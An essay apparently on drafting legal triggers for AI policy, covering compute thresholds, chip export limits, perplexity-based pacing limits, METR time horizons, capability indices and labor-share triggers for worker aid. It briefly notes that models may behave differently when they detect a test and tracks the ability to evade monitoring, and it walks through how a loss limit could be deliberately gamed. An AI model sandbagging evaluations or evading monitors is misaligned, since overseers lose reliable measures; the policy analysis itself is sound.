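*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the best case for basing a threshold on compute. Compute is easy to calculate, companies can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. More compute generally means a more capable model, so a company that cuts compute to avoid the rule usually gets a weaker model. Compute is also expensive, which keeps most small firms out of scope. Testing a model's abilities is a better guide to risk, but it is harder and comes later.

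They conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, and closer study to decide which safeguards a model needs. They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher whose critique they answer, doubts that it tracks risk well enough even for that first selection and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when it answers a question, and this additional computing can improve the answer considerably.

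Kaplan's disclosure supports Hooker's criticism of the 10²⁶ threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that threshold, and it inspired later US bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. By 2026 the threshold was too high to catch some models that advanced the frontier. But this is more an argument against the number than against a filter. The EU's lower threshold probably still catches many of those models, and a low threshold does limited harm when a company can rebut the presumption. Heim and Koessler had warned that better algorithms would weaken any fixed threshold and that regulators should update it.

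Their recommendation to count only pretraining, the first and largest stage, now looks weaker. They made it because later training usually added about 1% to pretraining compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. In the example above, 5% was enough to push the model over the threshold. They also cite estimates that later improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Anthropic now attributes a large part of its models' progress to reinforcement learning, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A rule that left out reinforcement learning would miss a growing share of training.

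backslashN draws a broader conclusion, that plans to slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters are in trouble if frontier models need so little compute. That concern is more serious for a treaty that depends on finding secret training runs than for a law that makes known companies report theirs.

### Looking for models just below the line

When a rule starts at a certain size, some firms that would have grown slightly past it stop just short. Economists call this bunching. In France, many labor regulations begin at 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found far fewer French firms with 50 employees than with 49, and estimated that the regulations cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labor would.

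The economist Justin McCrary proposed a standard test for this kind of gap in 2008. The researcher counts firms in narrow size bands, fits a smooth curve to the counts on each side of the line, and compares the heights at which the two curves reach it:

gap = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below).

Without bunching, the gap should be close to zero. If the curves reach 300 firms at the threshold from below and 150 from above, the gap is ln(150/300), or about −0.69. With a standard error of 0.1, a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

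The test does not show how firms stayed below the line. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found that the drop in the number of firms at 50 employees was much smaller in payroll records than in tax filings. Some firms had apparently changed the headcount they reported rather than the number of people they employed. Comparing a company's compute estimate with its chip-usage logs could reveal a similar discrepancy.

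A regulator will usually have too few AI models for a density test. Suppose eight models fall within 20% of the threshold and each is equally likely to land on either side. Six or more would still land below it 14% of the time. Seven or more would be better evidence, because that would happen by chance only 3.5% of the time, but errors of up to 30% in the compute estimates could move several models across the threshold in either direction.

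The regulator also needs data on models below the threshold, which it will not get if developers only have to report models above it. A law could require developers to file a one-page notice for any training run that uses at least half the threshold amount of compute. Auditors could then ask why a particular run stopped at 98% of the threshold, without waiting for a statistical pattern to appear across many runs.

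### Chips built to fit the export limits

US limits on exporting AI chips to China show how quickly companies can redesign a product around a published number. The Commerce Department's October 2022 rule restricted chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second between chips. The processing score is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value.

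Nvidia's A100 had a processing score of 4,992 and a data rate of 600, so it needed a license. The next month Nvidia announced the A800 for China, with the same score and a data rate of 400. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a more powerful chip that Nvidia had adapted in the same way.

In October 2023 the department dropped the data-rate condition. A processing score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a chip, and so was a score of 1,600 if the chip was also very powerful for its size. A second tier of restrictions began at 2,400 for chips that were less powerful for their size. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It also had very fast memory, which helps with running a finished model but which the rule did not measure. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a license for the H20 and for other chips with similar memory or data rates.

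In January 2026 the department began to review license applications case by case for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. That range includes Nvidia's H200, which is much more powerful than the A100 that the first rule restricted.

Nvidia's redesigned chips complied with the published limits. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met both of two conditions, so changing the less valuable feature was enough to avoid it. The 2023 rule restricted chips that met either condition, which was harder to design around, but it still left out memory. A drafter who wants two indicators to close gaps should therefore join them with "or." SB 53 joins compute and revenue with "and" for its heaviest duties, but it does so to exempt small companies.

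### Choosing a remedy

The threshold can be low if it creates only a rebuttable presumption, because a company with a harmless model can then present evidence that it is harmless. The regulator's staff would have to review that evidence. If companies filed rebuttals for one in five of the models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2028, the Commission would have to decide about 20 to 60 cases. It could spend less time on each if it published its reasons, because later companies would know which arguments work.

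Aggregating compute prevents a company from staying under the threshold by dividing one project into several smaller ones. The guidelines already treat everything a developer does to its own model after the start of pretraining as one model. When another firm modifies the model, that firm generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. This exempts thousands of minor modifications. But if each modification were counted separately, three that each used 30% of the original compute would nearly double the total without triggering those duties. The definition should add successive modifications together, including those by affiliates.

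A second indicator can catch models that a compute threshold misses. Some state bills use spending. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and applies to companies that spent at least $100 million over the past year and at least $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Spending appears in audited accounts, but a fixed dollar threshold becomes outdated as chips get cheaper, just as a compute threshold does as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler suggest adding the number of users, which identifies widely used models but only after release. The most direct addition is a test of the model's abilities, if the test is reliable.

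A state can also impose some duties regardless of any threshold. In November 2026 a California report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such standards reduce what a company gains by staying below 10²⁶, although they raise costs for small firms.

Scheduled updates prevent an outdated threshold from staying in force through neglect. California has a schedule, but its officials can only recommend changes, while the Commission can change the threshold but has no fixed timetable for doing so. A law could combine the two by requiring the agency to publish a new threshold or confirm the old one each year, within the limits on delegation described earlier. Legislators should also specify whether the threshold tracks models' capabilities or the size of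 the largest training runs, because otherwise the agency will have no basis for deciding whether to raise or lower it.

A threshold tied to the largest training run rises automatically as that run grows. In their median forecast, Kumar and Manning expect a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run to capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a manageable number for a regulator. The table applies this rule and three others to invented models, assuming that the largest run so far used 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

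| Rule | Average model, 1.008 × 10²⁵ | Leading model, 6 × 10²⁵ | Large but outdated model, 2 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line at 10²⁶ | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Presumption above 10²⁵ | Covered, may rebut | Covered | Covered, may rebut |
| 10²⁶, or abilities that match the leaders | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| One-tenth of the largest run | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

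The serious flaw in the last rule is that a model can lose coverage without becoming any less capable. If another company completes a run of 10²⁷ operations, the threshold rises from 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and the leading model is no longer covered. An overestimate of the largest run has the same effect, and Kaplan says outside estimates have typically been too high. Such a rule needs audited figures from the companies, and it should keep covering any model it already covers.

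For a law meant to find potentially dangerous models, the presumption is the best starting point of the four. It covers the leading model without relying on a new test or on a competitor's compute, and it gives the other two a way out. The definition could read:

> A developer shall notify the agency before training a model if the upper end of its compute estimate exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The estimate includes pretraining, all later training, including after release, and the generation of private training data, whether the data is kept or discarded. Compute that affiliates use on the same model counts toward the same total. A model distilled from a covered model is presumed to be covered. The agency may designate a model below the threshold as covered if its abilities match those of the most capable models. Each year the agency shall publish a new threshold or confirm the existing one, and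 give its reasons.

Under this wording, the company in the example would have to notify the agency before it began, because its first estimate of 9.6 × 10²⁴ has an upper end of 1.25 × 10²⁵ with a 30% margin. The agency would then already know about the model when the company added the last 5%.

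## Using capability tests and training loss as limits

Pretraining loss reflects improvements in training methods that a compute threshold does not capture. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that AI companies use pretraining loss to set industry-wide limits.

Companies would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements," and promise not to cross the first until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Further limits would follow.

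Pachocki's proposal has an indicator and the outline of an exit, but it lacks other parts of a trigger. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. He also does not say who would decide whether a company has reached it. The exit will be hard to write. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. Unless the agreement says what a new monitor must be able to detect, the limit could last forever or end whenever the companies declare success.

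### What the loss measures

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. If it gives the actual next token probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Log-perplexity is the average loss over a test text.

Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.22, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.84. Perplexity is *e*^0.84, or about 2.3, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. The test text must be "held out," or kept out of the training data, because otherwise the model could score well by memorizing it.

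OpenAI published values for its own models with the proposal. The first two columns below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third assumes natural logarithms and converts each value to the probability that the model typically gave the correct token.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
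| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki does not know what those capabilities will be. His range comes from extending a recent trend, so a limit set there would not mark a known danger. He also lists an "unknown floor" as a problem with the proposal. Some text is impossible to predict, so the loss can never reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go.

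The trend in pretraining loss changed in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published values, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier pace but less than five months at the recent one. If a legislature set a limit using the earlier trend, companies could reach it before the law took effect.

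Measurement problems could explain some of the change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact, though the post doubts that it is. A drafter can calculate how much test text a limit needs. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5, an average over 10,000 independent tokens has a standard error of 1.5/√10,000, or 0.015, which equals about eight months of progress at the old pace. A million tokens would reduce the standard error to 0.0015. Real tokens are not independent, so the set should be larger still.

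### Comparing companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on text from their own codebases, so only the slopes of their loss curves are comparable, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply to Pachocki.

Companies also split words into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. One splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.73, so only the second model falls below a limit of 0.80. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this difference is not hard. They are right, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters gives both models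 in the example the same score.

Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes, can also distort a single company's record. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the published series may not correct for the change.

Testing every model on the same text would solve most of this problem. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) is a fixed benchmark that measures how well models predict 546 kinds of text, since a good score on one kind need not carry over to another. A limit could use a similar mixture that an outside body keeps secret.

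### Equal loss, unequal ability

The more serious objection is that loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In his reply, Kaplan compares OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index. The figures here come from oaoage.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
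| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic chose the tests behind these scores, but OpenAI's data also show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and is far more capable.

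A limit on loss would also give companies more reason to improve their models through reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Kaplan thinks this kind of progress could be more dangerous. Companies could also keep inventing better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit then ended, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump.

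### Gaming the loss, and why a limit might still help

Companies usually want good test scores, but under this limit they would want bad ones. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model trained never to produce the letter "Z" could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter.

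A subtler manipulation would also evade the limit. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.74, and its developer lowers the probability the model gives to 1% of the test's tokens from 0.9 to 0.001. The loss on each of those tokens rises from 0.1 to 6.9, which adds 0.068 to the average. The model now scores about 0.81 and falls outside a limit that covers models with a loss below 0.80, while keeping almost all of its useful ability.

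Larsen and his coauthors, writing for the AI Futures Project, suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities return. In the example, a short run on ordinary text would probably bring the loss back toward 0.74. Other cases are less clear, because a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also change its loss.

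Even so, they favor the limit, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates. They expect auditors to notice blatant gaming and the companies to amend the standard afterward. The limit ignores later training, which they see as a reason to add more limits rather than reject this one. A later jump from unused methods would make the limit harmful only if the jump's harm outweighed the benefit of the time gained beforehand.

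This is a good defense of starting with an imperfect rule, but they weaken it by conceding that it is plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, every developer could obey a limit on loss and the limit would still not prevent the development that worries them most. They would prefer other ways of slowing AI, with this limit as one component.

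Kaplan instead proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants to share data with OpenAI and other companies. A law should join these measures with "or," as the 2023 limits on chip exports did, so that reaching any one threshold triggers it.

### How a time horizon is built

One well-known measure of capability is the time horizon published by METR. It describes how long a task takes a human expert, not how long an AI system works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

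1. METR pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. Where nobody has finished a task, an expert estimates the time.
2. An AI model attempts each task several times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

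where *t* is the task length, *h* is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the model should succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

METR changed its time-horizon estimates twice in early 2026. First it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum commentary, the new estimates showed faster progress than the old trend, in which horizons doubled every seven months. Then in March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. A published horizon of 12 hours could therefore have dropped to 9.6 hours, in which case a trigger set at 10 hours would have fired because of the mistake.

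### Why the strongest models are hardest to score

METR (2026) tested how much its result for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, depended on the method. The last column applies a hypothetical 10-hour trigger to each result.

| Calculation | 50% time horizon | Trigger fires? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours | Yes |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours | Yes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours | No |
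| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | No |

Oddly, better results lowered the score in the third row. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve and push its midpoint toward longer tasks, so eliminating those failures moves the midpoint back toward shorter ones. A company could therefore get below the limit by making its model more reliable on very easy tasks.

The fourth row shows how much a few tasks can change a result. Most of the difference came from a handful of public AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

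The test used only about 230 tasks, none of which took people longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks often makes the measured horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If that range is a 95% interval, applying the earlier formula for revisions to the logarithm of the horizon gives a 30% chance that a model measured at 12 hours is really below 10. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

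A ceiling like this matters less when the threshold is far below it. If a test can show only that a model's horizon is "at least 16 hours", we know the model has passed a four-hour threshold but not whether it has passed a 20-hour one.

METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These additions let the test measure more capable models but make scoring harder. In one new task, models design AI evaluations, which METR staff must then judge.

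The pace of growth may be a safer indicator than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a large systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A drafter who used growth would need to allow for the fact that equal growth in the horizon does not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

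The certifier also needs the right to have models tested. METR does not promise to evaluate every important model, and a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

### How an index can change old scores

A capability index combines many tests so that it can remain useful after AI models have mastered some of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses 41 tests, according to Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the index's statistical model, which puts test difficulty and AI models' ability on one scale. An AI model scores higher if it does well on harder tests.

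The program estimates all the scores together, so adding a benchmark or a model can slightly shift other scores, even for models whose data have not changed. In July 2026, Epoch AI added seven benchmarks to the index at once (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The scale is fixed at two points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and one version of GPT-5 at 150, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* calls keeping them there a "rough plan."

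Fixed points do not hold the other scores still. Suppose the statistical model puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.0, GPT-5 at 2.0 and a newer model at 2.4 on its internal scale. The newer model's index is

130 + 20 × (2.4 − 1.0) / (2.0 − 1.0) = 158.

New tests then raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.2 and leave the other two unchanged. The newer model's index becomes

130 + 20 × (2.4 − 1.0) / (2.2 − 1.0) ≈ 153.

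A law that restricts models scoring 155 or more would no longer cover this model, although nobody has retested it and it is as capable as before.

Re-scoring models near the threshold reveals the problem. Suppose a second model, at 2.1, scored 152 before the update and about 148 afterward. The threshold of 155 was halfway between the two models' old scores. The midpoint of their new scores is about 151, so moving the threshold there keeps the newer model covered. If the update had instead put the second model above the newer one, no rescaling would have preserved the threshold's old meaning, and an expert would have to decide.

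The law must also specify which organization's index it uses. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference note, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method using hundreds of mostly internal tests, so a score of 149 on its version is not directly comparable to 149 on the public index.

### Clauses for a limit that depends on a test

Errors in a test can keep scores below a trigger's threshold, however capable models become. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A trigger set at 95% would therefore never fire. The law needs to specify what happens by default when scores reach a test's ceiling.

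Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. A certificate should therefore state only what a model did under the test conditions, and a low score should not count as proof that the model lacks an ability.

For a law that restricts the most capable models, the clauses could read:

> The testing body shall keep a fixed, secret set of held-out text and measure loss on it per character. Developers shall keep a copy of each model as it was at the end of pretraining and let the body test it. A capability score counts only if it comes from the version of the index named in the schedule to this Act. Before a new version of the index takes effect, the testing body shall score at least six reference models on both versions, three on each side of the threshold, and move the threshold to keep its place among them. If a reference model changes sides, an independent expert shall set the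 threshold, and covered models remain covered until the expert decides. The testing body shall publish the highest score that each test can measure reliably. If a model exceeds that score and the threshold is higher still, the model counts as having crossed the threshold until a better test shows otherwise.

Under the last clause, an outdated test counts against developers, who can afford to help pay for a new one. The clause will sometimes restrict a model that is below the threshold, but without it, a limit on the most capable models would stop applying once they became too capable for the test to measure.

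## Triggering support when AI displaces workers

Job statistics are better established than tests of AI capability, but none of them measures how many people lost work because of AI. Three proposals from 2026 would nevertheless start or expand help for workers automatically. Two come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The third, an "AI Dividend," appears in *AI Is Moving Fast* by Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and announced the dividend while running for Congress.

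| Proposal | Indicator | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tiers | Unemployment rate, with labor share, wages, underemployment and labor force participation as secondary signals | About 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks | Investment accounts for citizens, then wider unemployment insurance and retraining, then long-term income replacement |
| OpenAI's adaptive safety nets | "AI-driven disruption," undefined | None given | More cash support, training and wage insurance |
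| Bores's AI Dividend | Participation, wages in affected sectors, or AI-driven productivity without job growth | None given | Direct payments, training and AI oversight |

Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

### What the proposals leave undefined

Only Anthropic gives numbers, and one of them, "historical peaks", is unclear. It could mean the 14.8% unemployment of April 2020, the highest rate since the official monthly series began in 1948, or the roughly 25% of 1933. In a labor force of 170 million, the difference is about 17 million people. The framework also doesn't specify how long unemployment must stay above a threshold, or how officials should use the secondary signals. If labor's share of income collapsed while unemployment stayed at 5%, officials could not tell whether to start the second tier.

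Some of Anthropic's policies need an upper threshold at which they end. The company warns that measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting restructuring, because they tie income more closely to having a job. It expects to phase out some of them as conditions approach the third tier, but doesn't specify a number that would trigger the phase-out.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory," so the missing thresholds are unsurprising. The larger difficulty is that a trigger based on "AI-driven disruption" depends on what caused the job losses.

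Bores chooses more specific indicators but doesn't say how long a "sustained" decline in participation lasts or which sectors count as affected. His productivity test could also give different results depending on which data release and period it uses. Suppose it fired when productivity grew at an annual rate of at least 4% and hours worked did not grow. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 showed productivity up 3.6% and hours up 0.1%, so the test would not have fired. A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised these figures to 4.9% and zero, so it would have fired. Over the whole year productivity rose only 2.4%, and the data don't show how much of that came from AI.

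The dividend's funding may also arrive too late. Bores would tax AI use, change the tax treatment of AI investment and give the government warrants, which are rights to buy shares in AI companies at a set price. The warrants pay off only if those companies become far more valuable. Participation could fall before that happens, so the law should let the government borrow against later revenue or pay the first dividends from another source.

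### Four scenarios for testing a trigger

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, describe four ways AI could change the US economy over 30 years. They don't assign probabilities to these scenarios, which they think would be extremely difficult. Someone drafting a trigger can still use the scenarios to check what each indicator would miss. The last column follows from their assumptions about who receives the extra income.

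| Scenario | Unemployment | Participation | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incomes rise in proportion | No change | No change | No change |
| All gains go to the top fifth by income | No change | No change | No change |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | +1 point | −1 point | Little change |
| Capital gains and many jobs disappear for good | +2 points | −4 points | Falls sharply |

Anthropic's 10% threshold might not be reached even in the last scenario. Suppose unemployment would otherwise be 4.5% and participation 62%, so that 59.2% of adults have jobs. After 30 years, unemployment is 6.5%, participation is 58% and only 54.2% of adults have jobs. One adult in 20 has lost work, but most of them have stopped looking, so they no longer count as unemployed. If the same jobs had disappeared within a few months, before anyone gave up looking, unemployment would have been about 12.5%.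 The unemployment rate is therefore a good indicator of job loss only when the loss is sudden.

The labor share would show a shift of income from workers to owners of capital. Dynan and colleagues assume that GDP ends up about 9% higher after one decade, 21% after two and 35% after three, with all the gains going to owners of capital. If the labor share would otherwise have stayed at 58%, it would fall to about 53%, 48% and 43%. Subtracting lost wages would lower it further.

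Neither indicator moves in the scenario where all gains go to the top fifth. The labor share counts an executive's salary and a cleaner's wage alike, so it can't show a shift from one to the other. A law meant to address that kind of inequality needs a different indicator, such as median pay.

### What counts as pay

The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labor share at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) gives 49.6% for the same quarter. Both figures can be right because they measure different things, but a trigger set to activate below 50% would have done so only with the second.

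| Variant | Pay counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics headline figure (52.7%) | Employees' wages and benefits, plus an estimate for the self-employed | Output of businesses outside farming |
| Employee compensation in national income (49.6%) | Employees' wages and benefits | Gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy |
| Employees of nonfinancial corporations | Employees' wages and benefits | Output of those corporations |
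| Net labor share | Either definition of pay | Income after subtracting the wear and aging of capital |

The corporate series in FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2025) largely avoids the problem of splitting self-employed people's income between labor and capital. A self-employed plumber who earns $90,000 receives some of it for working and some for owning a van and tools, but no record shows how much comes from each.

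Suppose an economy has an income of 100. Employees receive 50, the self-employed 10, and companies and landlords 40. The self-employed work 14% as many hours as employees do.

| Treatment of self-employed income | Calculation | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of pay | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Divide it as the other 90 is divided | 50 / 90 | 55.6% |
| Assume employees' average hourly pay | (50 + 7) / 100 | 57% |
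| Count all of it as pay | (50 + 10) / 100 | 60% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees. A trigger at 56% would fire under the first two treatments in the table but not the others. Companies can also change an employees-only share by reclassifying workers. If employees who earn 3 out of a total income of 100 become contractors doing the same work for the same money, that share drops from 50% to 47%.

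Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, attributed about a third of the decline in the published US labor share over the previous 25 years to the way statisticians estimate the pay of the self-employed. They regarded the rest as real and thought the leading explanation was companies moving labor-intensive work abroad.

### When software becomes an investment

A larger distortion comes from how statisticians treat software. When they calculate what a business has produced, they subtract software spending if they class it as a running cost, but not if they class it as an investment, like a machine.

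Suppose workers receive 58 in an economy of 100, so the labor share is 58%. The statistics agency then reclassifies 5 of software spending as investment. Output rises to 105 and the share becomes

58 / 105 = 55.2%.

A trigger set at 56% fires, although nobody's pay has changed.

The United States made this change for software in 1999 and for research and development in 2013. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) recalculates the US labor share with such spending treated as a cost again. The long decline disappears, and the paper attributes all of it to the accounting change. This result can't be added to the one-third from the earlier study, because the two start from different measures of the labor share.

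One reply is that the new treatment is better accounting, because software often lasts for years and the companies that own it receive the income it produces. On this view, the old method hid part of the owners' income, and the decline in labor's share is real. Koh and his coauthors question whether all the extra income should count as capital's, since some of it may reward the people who created the software. Both sides could accept that the decline shows a growing role for software and research, and that it does not show that anyone's wages fell.

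Much software also becomes obsolete quickly, so part of the extra output only replaces what companies have lost. If older software worth 4.5 becomes obsolete in the same year, net output is 100.5 and the net labor share is 57.7%, close to where it started. *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?* (Bridgman, 2018) found that the US labor share fell considerably less after subtracting depreciation and production taxes from output.

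The linking method described earlier would lower the 56% threshold to 56 / 1.05, or 53.3%. That works only while software spending stays near 5. If it grows to 12 and nothing else changes, the share falls to 58 / 112, or 51.8%, and the trigger still fires. An AI boom could cause this, because companies are spending heavily on software and research. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, also recommends counting data as an asset, which will raise measured output when countries adopt it.

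Neither study covers the most recent decline. The economist Gregory Daco says the productivity gains behind it largely predate the AI boom and credits older automation, restrained hiring and capital spending (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*). A trigger set to fire at a record low would have fired in each of the first three quarters of 2026, even though the decline may have had little to do with AI.

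### How far the labor share gets revised

Quarterly revisions are small compared with the long decline, but they can move a figure across a nearby threshold. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a jobs website, reported a first estimate of 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the revised figure as 53.7%. A trigger set to fire below 54% would have stayed off under the first estimate and fired under the revised one.

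Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported a labor share of 52.9% for the second quarter, and the September revision lowered it to 52.8%. Later data seem to have raised it again. The labor share equals labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of that output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now reports that unit labor costs fell at an annual rate of 2.0% in the third quarter, when the share was 52.7%. The second-quarter share was therefore about 53.0% if prices did not change, or about 53.2% if business prices rose as fast as consumer prices.

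These two quarters suggest that revisions of 0.1 to 0.4 points are common, but they are too few to estimate a reliable average. If revisions are news with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, then by the earlier formula a first print of 52.7% has about a 16% chance of being revised to 53% or higher.

A law that measures the fall from a past year should take both numbers from the same data vintage. Crosby, for example, contrasts the 52.8% with 63.9% in early 2000, but the 63.9% comes from an article the bureau published in 2017.

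### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

If AI aid were triggered by a count of jobs lost to AI, the trigger would depend mostly on what employers choose to report. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while fear of a levy or bad publicity may lead another to call the same layoffs a reorganization.

Suppose aid begins when employers report 100,000 AI layoffs in a quarter. If the true number is 80,000 and companies attribute another 30,000 ordinary layoffs to AI, the aid starts by mistake. If the true number is 150,000 and companies attribute half of them to other causes, the count is 75,000 and the aid doesn't start. Both errors can happen without employers lying, because many layoffs have several causes. The count also leaves out people companies don't hire because AI does the work.

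Researchers disagree about the cause even when they have good data. In The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*, the economist Martha Gimbel doubts that AI explains the weak entry-level employment mentioned earlier. The declines began immediately after ChatGPT appeared, before companies had worked out how to use it commercially. She suspects general economic conditions explain at least some of them.

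Predictions about which workers will need help are also risky to rely on. Gimbel recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. If Congress had created aid for radiologists, it would have supported the wrong people.

### Help without proof of cause

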